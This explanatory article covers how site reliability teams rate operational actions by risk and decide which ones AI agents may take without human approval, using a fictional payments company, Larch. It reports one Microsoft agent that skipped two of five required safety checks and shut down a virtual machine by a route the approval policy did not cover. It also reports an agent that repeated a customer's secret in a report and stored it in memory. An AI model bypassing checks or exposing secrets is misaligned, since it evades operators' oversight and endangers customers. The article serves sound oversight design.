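# Delegating site reliability work to AI agents by risk, and dividing responsibility for the result

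## What site reliability engineers do and what AI agents now do for them

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping a software service available, fast and correct. Google started the discipline more than twenty years ago to run services such as Search and Gmail, and many other companies have since adopted it. Site reliability engineers review designs before launch, plan capacity, write software that monitors and repairs other software, and respond when something breaks.

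Since 2025, site reliability engineers have been handing part of this work to AI agents. An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools to investigate a problem and take actions over several steps. Some tools only read information, such as a service's logs, while others change the live system that customers are using. Google has built such agents for its own services, while Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sell theirs to customers.

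### An outage from alert to written review

Larch is a fictional company that processes card payments for online shops. It receives about 1,000 payment requests a minute and runs four copies of its service, called cells. A load balancer routes the incoming requests, sending about 250 a minute to each cell.

Larch's service level objective (SLO), its target for how well the service should work, is for 99.9% of payment requests to succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the company will accept before it puts reliability work ahead of new features. Larch receives 43.2 million payment requests in 30 days, so its error budget is 43,200 failed requests.

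At 14:00 on a Tuesday, a developer starts a deployment, which means putting a new version of the software into service. Larch deploys to one cell first, cell C, in case the version is bad. The new version holds database connections open for too long, so cell C runs out of them. As a result, 40% of the cell's requests start to fail, and about 100 payments are lost each minute.

At 14:06 an automatic alert reaches the on-call engineer, the person on duty to respond when the service fails. The alert shows only that too many payments are failing. The engineer opens the runbook (Google's engineers usually say playbook), which has written instructions for a known kind of problem, and works through its checks. The graphs show failures only in cell C. The record of recent changes shows the 14:00 deployment. The error messages mention database connections, so the database itself could also be at fault,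 and the engineer needs several minutes to rule that out.

At 14:26 the engineer drains cell C, setting the load balancer to send it no more traffic, and payments stop failing. Draining the cell is a mitigation, which is an action that stops the harm to users, whether or not it removes the cause. The faulty version is still running in cell C. The other three cells each carry a third more traffic. They can handle this on a Tuesday afternoon but might not on the Friday before Christmas. About 2,600 payments have failed during the outage, using 6% of the error budget.

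The rest can go more slowly. The engineer performs a rollback, replacing the new version with the previous one, checks that cell C works, and gives it back its share of the traffic. The next morning the developer repairs the fault by correcting the code and adding a test for it. Within the week the team writes a postmortem, a review of what happened, why, and what work should prevent a repeat.

Of the twenty minutes between the alert and the mitigation, the engineer spent less than one draining the cell and nearly all the rest finding out which part of the service had failed and what had changed there. Agents took over this diagnostic work first.

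### How an agent differs from a script

Larch had plenty of automation before it used AI, including scripts. A script is a fixed set of instructions in which a programmer specifies each condition and the response to it. For example, one of Larch's scripts might roll back any deployment if failures in the cell pass 20% within fifteen minutes. An engineer can read the script and know how it will respond to each condition.

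Such a script would have dealt with Tuesday's outage faster than the engineer did, and more cheaply than any language model. *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser's article on how Google uses agents, includes the design principle that AI need not replace operations that conventional automation already handles well. The script's weakness is outages that its programmer did not foresee. If an expired security certificate had caused the same failures, a rollback would not have fixed them, and a rollback is the only step the script can take.

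An agent starts with a goal, a set of tools and the alert. The model chooses a first step, such as a log search, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. *AI in SRE*, the longer white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues that accompanies the article, describes this loop in AI Operator, Google's first responder to alerts. AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, identifies a probable cause and selects a mitigation. It then waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. If the incident continues, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its operating limits, it hands the incident to a person with a record of what it has tried.

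Reading a script once, before it goes into use, settles most questions about its behaviour, but no equivalent review exists for an agent. A team can list the agent's tools and withhold some of them, but it can't write out in advance every sequence in which the agent might use them, on which cell, and at what hour. The same alert doesn't always lead to the same steps either, because today's AI systems are, in the words of Malesevic and Heiser, "not always deterministic". The team therefore has to control individual actions, either by limiting what the tools can do or by checking each action as the agent proposes it.

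### What agents do in production in 2026

The first step in an incident is investigation, which requires only read access. At Google, a system called AI Alert intercepts an alert before it reaches the engineer and spends about two minutes collecting evidence from monitoring, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the system attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data, and that it cannot change anything. Larch's engineer would have received the name of the cell and the time of the deployment along with the alert that payments were failing.

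The commercial products work in much the same way at this stage. The AWS agent starts when an alert or support ticket arrives and compares monitoring data, code and deployments to find the cause. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page describes a preview version of its Azure SRE Agent for Azure Container Apps customers. This version only reads and proposes fixes, and it asks for the user's approval even before reading. Reading is far safer than making changes, but an agent that wrongly blames the database still sends the engineer to the wrong place while payments keep failing.

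The three companies differ in how they handle changes to live systems. AI Operator mitigates minor incidents on its own, but a person must accept its suggestion before it carries out a critical operation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues place both arrangements on a scale of autonomy from fully manual to fully automatic, and Google also runs a separate safety check on each proposed change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not define "minor" or "critical", so an outsider cannot tell how much of the work needs a person's approval.

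Azure SRE Agent lets the customer choose whether changes need approval. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but a new incident response plan, the set of instructions the agent follows when an alert arrives, starts in Autonomous mode unless somebody changes the setting. Even in Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post to a chat channel without approval unless the team adds its own controls. A mistaken email to Larch's customers about lost payments would be hard to take back.

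Microsoft's *Beyond the pilot* (2026) uses an invented example to show how the company expects the approved route to work. A shop's checkout service slows down at 2:07 in the morning. The checkout team's agent traces the delay to a network gateway that belongs to another team and passes its evidence to that team's agent, which finds a configuration change made a few minutes before the slowdown. The agents do all the searching, but the rollback waits until the networking team's on-call engineer, who has authority over the gateway, approves it. Service returns to normal at 2:21.

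Microsoft also reports on its own use of the product. When it released the agent to all customers in March 2026, it reported more than 35,000 incidents mitigated across its services. By late August, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents from over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. The two totals cannot be compared to measure growth, because the first counts incidents mitigated and the second counts incidents processed. The 50% is a maximum rather than an average, and Microsoft does not break the incidents down by seriousness. The figures do show that agents at one very large company now routinely change live systems without a person.

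AWS has moved more cautiously. AWS (2025) previewed its agent on 2 December 2025 as DevOps Agent (now Ops Agent) and advised customers to give it read-only permissions during the preview. The general release followed at the end of March 2026. AWS's *Document history* dates the first instructions for "directed actions", changes an operator asks the agent to make, to 25 August 2026, and those for mitigation plans that run one stage at a time to 2 December. For each change, the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to reverse it, and AWS says nothing runs until a person approves.

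Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested directed actions within days of their release by breaking a demonstration system in two ways. Takayama first deleted a firewall rule, which cut the application off from its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out, because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. The second fault was a missing network route. After Takayama approved the change, the agent added the route and the application recovered. According to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent cannot delete a database or a server even with approval.

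Agents also do much of the writing that surrounds an incident. Malesevic and Heiser report that Google's agents summarise the responders' discussion, prepare handover notes for the next engineer on shift, and draft the postmortem. The agents also revise playbooks based on how engineers used them. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) follows an engineer and an agent working together on a simulated incident, from the first alert to the filing of follow-up tasks.

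### How much time the agents save

The usual measure of speed here is mean time to mitigate, the average time a team takes to stop the harm from an incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report two improvements in it at Google, one much larger than the other.

The smaller improvement has better evidence. Google built a tool that gives the on-call engineer a single probable cause for the incident and suggests ways to verify it. Google has enough incidents that it could run an A/B test comparing cases with and without the tool. The AI-generated hypotheses cut mean time to mitigate by 10%. Engineers still chose and carried out the mitigation, so the gain came only from the information the tool gave them.

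The larger figure, a reduction of roughly 44%, is for Google's Investigation Dashboards, which gather the evidence for an incident on one screen using more than a hundred automatic checks that product teams have written for their own services. The 44% applies to "supported incidents", presumably those for which suitable checks exist, and these may well be more familiar and easier to resolve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not state what they compared them with. It could have been the same kinds of incident before the dashboards existed, or incidents in which engineers did not use them, in which case the incidents themselves might have differed. Because the 44% covers only one group of incidents, it can't be added to the 10%.

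On Larch's outage, a 10% cut would have shortened the twenty minutes to eighteen and saved about 200 payments. A 44% cut would have shortened them to about eleven and saved nearly 900. But Google measured its own tools, and it published the percentages without the number of incidents, the underlying times or a margin of error. Both figures also come from tools that inform a person, who then acts. For AI Operator, which does change live systems, the white paper reports thousands of incidents handled but gives no time to mitigate. So far, most of the measured benefit of agents comes from informing people, which is the work where agents can do the least damage.

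### Four decisions for a team

Suppose Larch is now considering letting an agent drain cells. On that Tuesday, the agent might have done so by 14:09 and prevented about 1,700 failed payments. But the same action on a busier day could overload the three remaining cells and stop every payment the company handles.

Larch has to decide how risky the task is, which depends on the state of the other cells as well as on the action itself. It has to decide whether the agent may do the task alone, may do it with an engineer's approval, or must leave it to the engineer. It also has to decide when to change that arrangement, since an agent may drain cells correctly for six months, or may begin to make mistakes after a model update. Finally, it has to decide who answers for the result, because the products do not settle this for their buyers. When AWS released its agent to all customers, some developers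 objected that it came without an accountability model, as InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) reported.

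## Listing operational tasks and rating their risk

Companies sorted changes to their computer systems by risk long before AI agents could make them. The best-known scheme comes from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services, and divides changes into standard, normal and emergency.

An organisation approves a standard change in advance. According to AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud*, such a change starts from a defined event, follows documented and proven steps, and usually carries little risk. AWS's older *Change Management categories and priorities*, kept for historical reference, gives the example of a user requesting internal storage. A normal change, such as opening a firewall to traffic on an unusual port, has a less certain outcome, so somebody assesses and approves it first. The *Change Enablement* policy at Metro State, an American university, matches the depth of that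 assessment to the risk. An emergency change restores a failed service or closes a security hole. It still needs approval, but from a smaller group with the authority to decide quickly.

Draining cell C at Larch belongs in two of these categories. It is an emergency because payments are failing, but it is also like a standard change because engineers have done it many times from written instructions. The older AWS guide separates impact from urgency, since a high-impact incident may have low urgency if it won't affect the business until the end of the financial year. Failing payments make a drain more urgent and more valuable but don't make it any safer, so Larch leaves urgency out of its risk ratings.

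Approval in advance depends on the steps being the same every time, but an agent chooses its own steps. As a rule of thumb, the AWS guide recommends exempting from change tickets any resource that automation deploys without a person triggering it. This rule is meant for extra servers that start when traffic rises, all copied from one approved image. It would be dangerous for Larch to apply it to agents, because they also work without a person triggering each change, so nearly everything they do would be exempt. Larch can still approve kinds of action in advance, but it needs a list of them first.

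### Making the list

Larch starts with its runbooks, which list the actions engineers are supposed to take. Many of these are generic mitigations, an O'Reilly article's term for actions that help in many kinds of outages. Slides from a 2024 conference talk, published by USENIX, give six examples: rolling back a program, rolling back data, degrading the service (switching off less important features), adding capacity, blocking a harmful source of requests, and draining.

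Incident records show what engineers did, which often differs from what the runbooks describe. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) sorted the mitigations in incident tickets and postmortems. Rollbacks accounted for 15.2% of them, added capacity for 6.3%, restarts and rebuilds for 3.1%, and moving traffic to a healthy component for 2.7%. The largest group, at 22.4%, was ad hoc fixes, which engineers improvised for the situation. Ad hoc fixes made up 54.7% of mitigations in the other cloud services the study used for comparison. If Larch listed tasks only from its runbooks, it could miss a large part of the work.

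Most improvised fixes break down into ordinary operations. In one of the study's examples, a malicious user had bypassed the batch size limit. The engineers blocked the user, turned on a request header check, and set a maximum. Larch could list "block a user" and "change a limit" without foreseeing that incident, so its entries should be single operations rather than whole repairs.

The records are patchy. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, gathered public incident reports to test language models on them. They considered nine cloud systems and dropped three, CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud, because most of the reports gave too little detail on causes and mitigations. Many of the reports they collected recorded only that somebody had resolved the issue. Two of the researchers labelled each usable report separately. Their agreement was about 0.9 on the summaries, causes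 and mitigations in the Azure and Google reports, but only about 0.63 on those from GitHub and Atlassian, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Companies write public reports for customers, so Larch's internal tickets ought to be fuller. Even so, having two engineers extract the actions independently would be an easy precaution.

Google fills the gaps using records that engineers create as they work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system that builds a timeline from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, with entries such as "drained cell xx". When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar process for Microsoft's network agents. The system observes engineers at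 work, finds patterns across incidents of the same type, and turns them into playbooks that state the conditions for each step. Each playbook must then produce the correct outcome on historical data.

Larch's command history shows that engineers sometimes raise the database connection limit by hand, an action missing from every runbook. The team also adds two kinds of entry that are easy to forget. One is the reverse of each action, because returning traffic to cell C while the faulty version is still running would restart the outage. The other is anything sent outside the company, such as an email to the shops.

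### Five factors

Larch rates each entry on five factors.

Reversibility is how fully and how quickly the team can undo an action's effects. An action may be hard to reverse even if an opposite command exists. For example, Azure has commands to deallocate a virtual machine (a computer run as software on shared hardware) and to start it again. But deallocation gives up the machine's hardware and network addresses, as Trend Micro notes in its guidance for Azure customers, so the machine may come back at an address where other systems can't find it.

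Blast radius is how many users, services or machines a wrong action could harm. Malik's system estimates it before each change by checking which services and customers depend on the device, whether enough spare equipment remains to cover for it, and whether other work in progress could make the harm worse.

Criticality is how much the business depends on the target. The database that holds Larch's payment records and a developer's test server are each one machine, but only losing the database could close the company.

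Ease of checking is how quickly and reliably the team can tell whether an action worked. The payment graphs show a bad drain within a minute. A wrongly deleted refund might go unnoticed, and so uncorrected, until a shop does its accounts at the end of the month.

The last factor is the quality of the evidence for acting. Evidence is good if it is recent, comes from a reliable source, and agrees with other evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, sorts sources into three grades. Verified maps of the system are authoritative. Runbooks, tickets and postmortems are worth consulting but may be out of date. Chat logs and text from outside the company are untrusted.

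*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), gives a longer list of eleven task characteristics that bear on delegation. It includes reversibility, criticality, verifiability (ease of checking) and uncertainty, which covers much of what Larch means by evidence. It has no separate entry for the number of people or machines at risk. Most of the other characteristics, including complexity, duration, cost and subjectivity, are more useful for choosing who should do a task than for estimating the harm if it goes wrong. The paper's examples of irreversible tasks are deleting a database, making a financial trade and sending an external email, which supports Larch's decision to list its emails to shops.

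Other schemes sort actions into ranks. Malik uses four: read-only, low-risk modification, high-risk modification and destructive. He doesn't say where one rank ends and the next begins, and he also requires every action to be reversible, so it is unclear which destructive actions could be permitted. Bilal and colleagues use only two ranks but define them more clearly. A mitigation is low-risk if there is a well-tested way to undo it. It is high-risk if it changes something that the correctness of other software depends on, or has long-lasting side effects, such as a change to a database's structure or a permanent edit to its configuration. This test is easy to apply because a team can find out whether it has rehearsed a rollback. But with only two ranks, shutting down a little-used machine could get the same rating as deleting the payment records.

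Larch uses four risk tiers. Tier 0 actions only read data. Tier 1 actions make small changes that the team can quickly undo. Tier 2 actions could affect several cells or take a long time to fix, and Tier 3 actions could cause severe or permanent harm.

### Rating the operation, its target and its evidence

Assigning tiers by type of command would be simplest, but it would group tasks with very different risks. Azure SRE Agent sorts commands in roughly this way, according to Microsoft's documentation. It never runs delete commands, and in Review mode it needs approval for write commands. Write commands include both restarting a web application and creating a role assignment, which gives a person or program new permissions. A restart is over in a minute or so, but a mistaken permission could let an intruder into the payment records.

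In an account of their first year running the agent, Microsoft's engineers argue that a team should rate an operation, its target and the evidence for it together. Deallocating a machine is routine if it is a disposable test machine, but could be disastrous if a live service depends on it. The evidence also matters, because restarting a machine that has demonstrably stopped responding is very different from restarting one because of a check that never ran.

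They learned this from one of their own agents, which had to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine. Once, the logging service failed after the agent had completed three of them. The agent matched the situation to a past case in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, and shut the machine down without finishing the checks. The action also took a route that Microsoft's approval policy did not cover.

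The agent was authorized to deallocate machines and had been set up to do so. A risk rating based only on the command and its target would have been the same with three checks as with five. A rating that also included the evidence would have changed when the logs disappeared. The remembered case was evidence about an earlier situation, so it could not replace the two missing checks.

Microsoft is building a separate guard to make this three-part judgement and calls it the least settled part of its design. For now, its engineers say, the agent can read without approval, needs a person to approve every write, and cannot delete anything. These rules are stricter than the Autonomous mode the company sells, and the engineers do not explain the difference.

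### Six actions at Larch

Larch gives each change a score from 1 to 4 on the first four factors. It scores them in advance, assuming the evidence will be good.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Undone within a minute | Undone within an hour | Undone slowly or only in part | Permanent |
| Blast radius | A handful of payments at most | Up to one cell's share of payments | Several cells | All payments |
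| Criticality of target | Nothing customers use | One of several live copies | A live part with no spare | Payment records, or a part every payment needs |
| Ease of checking | Clear within minutes | Clear within an hour | Clear the next day or later | No reliable check |

The highest of an action's four scores determines its tier. A 1 or 2 puts the action in Tier 1, a 3 in Tier 2, and a 4 in Tier 3. The table below applies this rule to six actions and also shows their average scores for comparison.

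| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Criticality | Checking | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Restart one instance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Roll back a release in one cell | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Drain one cell at 60% load | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Shut down a virtual machine that looks unused | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |
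| Delete and recreate a test environment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 |

Larch puts reading logs in Tier 0 only if it has stripped the logs of sensitive data such as card numbers and passwords. A payments company's logs can contain both, and nobody can undo a disclosure. One of Microsoft's agents found a password or key in a customer's code and repeated it in its report on the investigation. It also stored the secret in its memory, along with a reminder to leave it alone.

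An instance is one running copy of the payment program, and each cell has several, so restarting one interrupts few payments. The rollback is in Tier 1 because Larch has rehearsed it and this release did not change the database's structure. If it had, the previous version might be unable to read the newest payment records, and the rollback would move to Tier 3.

A virtual machine that looks unused because it is idle all day might send refunds to one small bank each night. If an agent removed it, no spare would take over, and nobody would learn of the mistake until the next morning.

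The fifth factor, evidence, applies when somebody proposes the action. Each entry lists the facts that must be established first, and the action moves up a tier if any of them is missing, out of date or contradicted. Shutting down a virtual machine after completing only three of five checks would therefore be in Tier 3.

### Why an average hides the worst score

The test environment is a copy of the payment service where Larch's developers try out changes. No customer uses it, and anyone can see at once whether the deletion worked. But it holds six weeks of test results that exist nowhere else. Recreating the environment would restore its name and settings but not the results. The deletion's scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1 average 1.75, the same as a rollback that the team could reverse within the hour. The average hides the permanent loss of data because the three low scores offset the 4.

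Giving reversibility more weight doesn't help much. On a plain average, shutting down the virtual machine scores 2.75 and looks much riskier than the deletion. The deletion would score higher only if reversibility had more than 62.5% of the total weight, with the other three factors sharing the rest. The score would then reflect little of the blast radius or criticality.

Bilal and colleagues propose a weighted score of this general type for network changes:

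Risk = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage)

Blast is the potential impact, Novelty is how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe, and Coverage is how thoroughly tests exercise the parts that the change touches. The team chooses the weights α, β and γ. The formula has no term for reversibility, so a small, familiar and well-tested deletion would score close to zero. The survey deals with this type of problem by also requiring a change to comply with policy and pass verification, however low its score. It also warns against letting good task accuracy offset a safety violation when researchers evaluate agents.

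The worst-factor rule has drawbacks. It treats the drain and the virtual machine deletion alike, although the deletion scores 3 on three factors and the drain on only one. One pessimistic score can push a useful action up a tier, and a cautious team may put so many tasks in Tier 3 that the ratings no longer help it choose between them. Larch accepts this because averaging the scores could give an irreversible action a low rating, which is worse. Larch can also lower an excessive rating by reducing the underlying risk. If the developers copy their test results elsewhere each night and can rebuild the environment from code within an hour, reversibility falls to 2 and the deletion moves to Tier 1. Some tools help teams assess that risk. AWS, for example, lets a team preview whether a proposed change would delete or replace critical resources.

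### The case against risk matrices

Larch's tables resemble a risk matrix, a grid that combines two or more rough scales into a rating. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for language models in engineering that combines four levels of autonomy with three levels of impact to give one of four levels of risk. Because autonomy is an input, Larch could not use this grid to rate a task before deciding how much autonomy to allow. It would have to start with the impact of an error and the risk it was willing to accept, then use the grid to find the level of autonomy.

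*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them entirely with fully quantitative methods. One problem is arithmetic on ordinal scales, which put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A 4 for reversibility is worse than a 2, but it isn't necessarily twice as bad, so an average of such scores has no clear meaning. Taking the highest score uses only the order. But it assumes that a 3 on one scale is about as serious as a 3 on another, which Larch's engineers have to judge when they write the table.

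Another problem is range compression, in which very different risks receive the same score. At Larch, a 2 for blast radius could mean thirty failed payments or several thousand.

A matrix can even put two risks in the wrong order, which Krisper calls risk inversion. Suppose Larch multiplied a likelihood score by an impact score. Likelihood scores 1 below 10% and 2 from 10% to 50%, while impact scores 2 between 1,000 and 50,000 failed payments. An action with a 9% chance of losing 40,000 payments would score 1 × 2 = 2, and one with an 11% chance of losing 1,100 would score 2 × 2 = 4. Yet the first action, with the lower score, has an expected loss of 3,600 payments, compared with 121 for the second.

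Fully quantifying the risk would avoid this, but it requires probabilities. Larch has never let an agent change anything, so it has no record of how often an agent gets a drain wrong, and borrowed figures would be falsely precise guesses. Larch can, however, measure capacity, which determines most of the risk of draining a cell.

### How the rating of a drain changes with load

Tuesday's drain gave each of the other three cells a third more traffic. With *n* equally loaded cells, draining one multiplies the load on each of the others by *n* / (*n* − 1).

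On Tuesday afternoon each cell runs at 60% of its capacity. Draining one raises the other three to 80%, and customers notice nothing. On the Friday before Christmas the cells start at 80%, so the same drain pushes the other three to about 107%. Larch would then receive about 1,333 payment requests a minute but have capacity for only 1,250.

Overloaded servers rarely just turn away the excess requests. They slow down for everyone, the shops' systems time out and retry, and the repeated requests add to the load until all three cells may stop working. If the cells did only turn away the excess, Larch would lose 83 payments a minute, fewer than the 133 it would lose to a fault like Tuesday's at that level of traffic.

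If the cells start at 75% load, draining one brings the rest to 100%. Above 75%, the blast radius is therefore every payment, and the drain is in Tier 3. At 60%, the remaining cells can carry the traffic after a drain, but if a second cell then failed, the last two would be at 120% each. The table therefore gives the drain a blast radius of 3, which puts it in Tier 2. Below 50%, two cells could carry all the traffic, so the drain falls to Tier 1. Larch would set both limits a few points lower in practice, because traffic can rise between the measurement and the drain.

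Papapanagiotou and colleagues make this point with the same action, noting that draining a cell may be low-risk normally but high-risk during a regional peak. Google's risk assessment also takes into account deployments in progress, other active incidents, the time of day and how much of the error budget remains. Other incidents matter because two people or agents might each see a load of 60% and drain a different cell. Either drain would be safe alone, but together they would overload the service.

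The risk of a rollback also depends on circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that as AI speeds up the writing of code, dozens of changes may enter a service quickly. Rolling back to the last good version could then remove security patches and other fixes released after the fault. Larch's rollback stays in Tier 1 only if it would undo nothing but the faulty release.

Larch therefore writes the conditions beside each rating, in a form that software can recompute when somebody proposes the action. The entry for draining a cell becomes three, one for each range of load. Larch also finds a new action for busy days, which is to halve the traffic to a faulty cell instead of stopping it. The load on the other three cells then rises from 80% to about 93%, and the failures should fall by at least half without overloading anything.

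## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

Larch now has an estimate of how much harm each action could do. It still has to decide whether the agent or an engineer gives final approval before an action runs. Engineers have been ranking the possible arrangements since the 1970s.

### Autonomy levels

An autonomy level is how much a machine may do without a person. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their robot arms. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 10 it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

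Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by splitting a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each part has its own level of automation, because a machine may do one part automatically and leave another to a person.

Google's scale for reliability work also goes function by function. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels:

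| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 Manual | Automatic | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 Assisted | Automatic | Automatic | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 Partial | Automatic | Automatic | Person | Automatic | Person |
| L3 High | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Person |
| L4 Full | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

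Larch handled Tuesday's outage at L0, since only the alert was automatic. At L1 an agent would have told the engineer that cell C began failing after the 14:00 deployment. At L2 it would also have proposed the drain and carried it out once the engineer approved, and at L3 it would have drained the cell without asking. If payments had kept failing after the drain, an L4 agent would have kept trying other fixes until the service was stable. The line between L3 and L4 is unclear in practice. Google's AI Operator already forms a new plan when an alert persists, yet Papapanagiotou and colleagues place it at L2 and L3.

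Larch uses Google's scale, but the same numbers mean different things on other scales. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also counts from L0 to L4, but its L3 agent needs approval for every change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role and puts the "approver" at level 4. A vendor's claim to sell a "level 3 agent" therefore means little unless the vendor names the scale.

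### A level for each kind of action

An agent's level of autonomy should be set separately for each action. This is less simple than giving the whole agent one level, but it accounts for the differences between its actions. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a database with clearing a cache, a store of temporary copies. Both might have a 70% chance of fixing a fault, but on scales from 0 to 1, the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. An agent equally skilled at both should therefore have more freedom to clear the cache than to restart the database.

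Zhao and colleagues argue that autonomy depends on what an organisation permits a system to do, and that a better model doesn't raise it. A sophisticated system that investigates with read-only access has less authority than a crude one that may perform a single recovery action. They examined 22 systems built on language models and found that 14 only gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and two could change a live system, both within narrow limits. Their audit draws on research papers and counts only the authority that an evaluation tested, so it misses much of what Google and Microsoft now run. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through "many narrow envelopes" of permitted actions, and doubt that one agent will be trusted with everything.

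According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, Azure SRE Agent customers instead choose Review or Autonomous mode for each incident response plan and each scheduled task. That mode covers whatever infrastructure changes the agent then chooses. At Larch, an alert about failing payments might lead to a harmless restart one day and a dangerous drain the next, both under the same mode. Customers can correct for this with tool access policies, which override the mode with a rule of allow, ask or deny for an individual tool. But these policies can treat the restart and the drain differently only if each has its own tool, because a rule for a general command-line tool would cover both.

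*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, sets a maximum level for each class of action. Larch does the same for every entry on its list, including the separate entries for draining a cell at different loads. The agent may start well below the maximum.

### When approval is worth its cost

Approval prevents some mistakes, but it takes an engineer's time and leaves the fault running in the meantime. Larch can compare the two in dollars using four quantities:

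- *p* is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong proposal runs.
- *d* is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer catches.
- *D* is the cost of the review and the delay.

If the agent acts alone, Larch loses *p* × *L* on average. If the agent asks first, Larch pays *D* every time, and the wrong proposals that the reviewer misses still run. The average cost is then *D* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is cheaper when

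*p* × *d* × *L* > *D*

The left side is the average loss that approval prevents.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trace this kind of comparison back to Chow's reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for figures that software reads from invoices and bank statements. Under that rule, review is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the chance that the figure is right, *r* is the chance that it is still wrong after review, and *c* is the cost of reviewing it. Substituting *q* = 1 − *p*, *r* = *p* × (1 − *d*) and *c* = *D* gives Larch's rule.

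Larch earns 30 cents on each payment, and an approval takes about three minutes. In an outage like Tuesday's, 300 more payments fail while the agent waits, so Larch loses $90 in fees. The engineer's time and the interruption add about $10, so *D* is $100. Until it has measurements, Larch assumes that a reviewer catches half of the wrong proposals.

It tries the rule on three proposals. Mistakenly rolling back a release in one cell could put the cell out of action for an hour, losing 15,000 payments, or $4,500 in fees, plus about $500 in staff time. A mistaken drain at 60% load could stop the whole service if another cell then failed, and a hundred minutes without payments would cost $30,000. Rolling back a release that changed the database's structure could corrupt the payment records, and repairing them and compensating the shops might cost $2 million. These are the worst outcomes that Larch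 considers plausible, so the results are biased towards having the agent ask.

| Proposal | *p* | *L* | Average cost of acting alone | Average cost of asking | Loss prevented by approval | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back one cell | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | $150 | $50 | Act alone |
| Drain one cell at 60% load | 2% | $30,000 | $600 | $400 | $300 | Ask |
| Roll back across a database change | 0.5% | $2 million | $10,000 | $5,100 | $5,000 | Ask |

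High accuracy alone does not justify letting an agent act without approval. The agent is least likely to be wrong about the database rollback, but approval is most useful there.

Approval also leaves an average loss of $5,000 on each database rollback, because the reviewer misses half the errors. Larch could reduce the loss further by copying the database before the rollback. If restoring the copy limited the loss from an error to $30,000, the average loss when the agent acts alone would fall from $10,000 to $150.

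### How the cost of asking varies

Larch left urgency out of its risk ratings, but urgency belongs in *D*. Shutting down a virtual machine that looks unused isn't urgent, so an approval costs only $10 of the engineer's time. Requiring approval would be worth that even if the agent were wrong only 1% of the time and each mistake cost $2,000.

In an outage, a slow reply makes asking for approval expensive. If the on-call engineer is asleep and takes fifteen minutes to answer, 1,500 payments fail at a cost of $450, which is more than the $300 in losses that requiring approval for a drain would prevent. By the rule, the agent should therefore drain the cell alone. This is uncomfortable because nobody would be watching if the drain went wrong. Larch could instead pay for a second on-call engineer, which would bring *D* back down.

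*D* also rises with the number of requests. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' time as a shared queue, in which each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it. A team that calculates *D* from a single request on a quiet afternoon will underestimate it for a large outage, when several agents may be sending requests to the same engineer.

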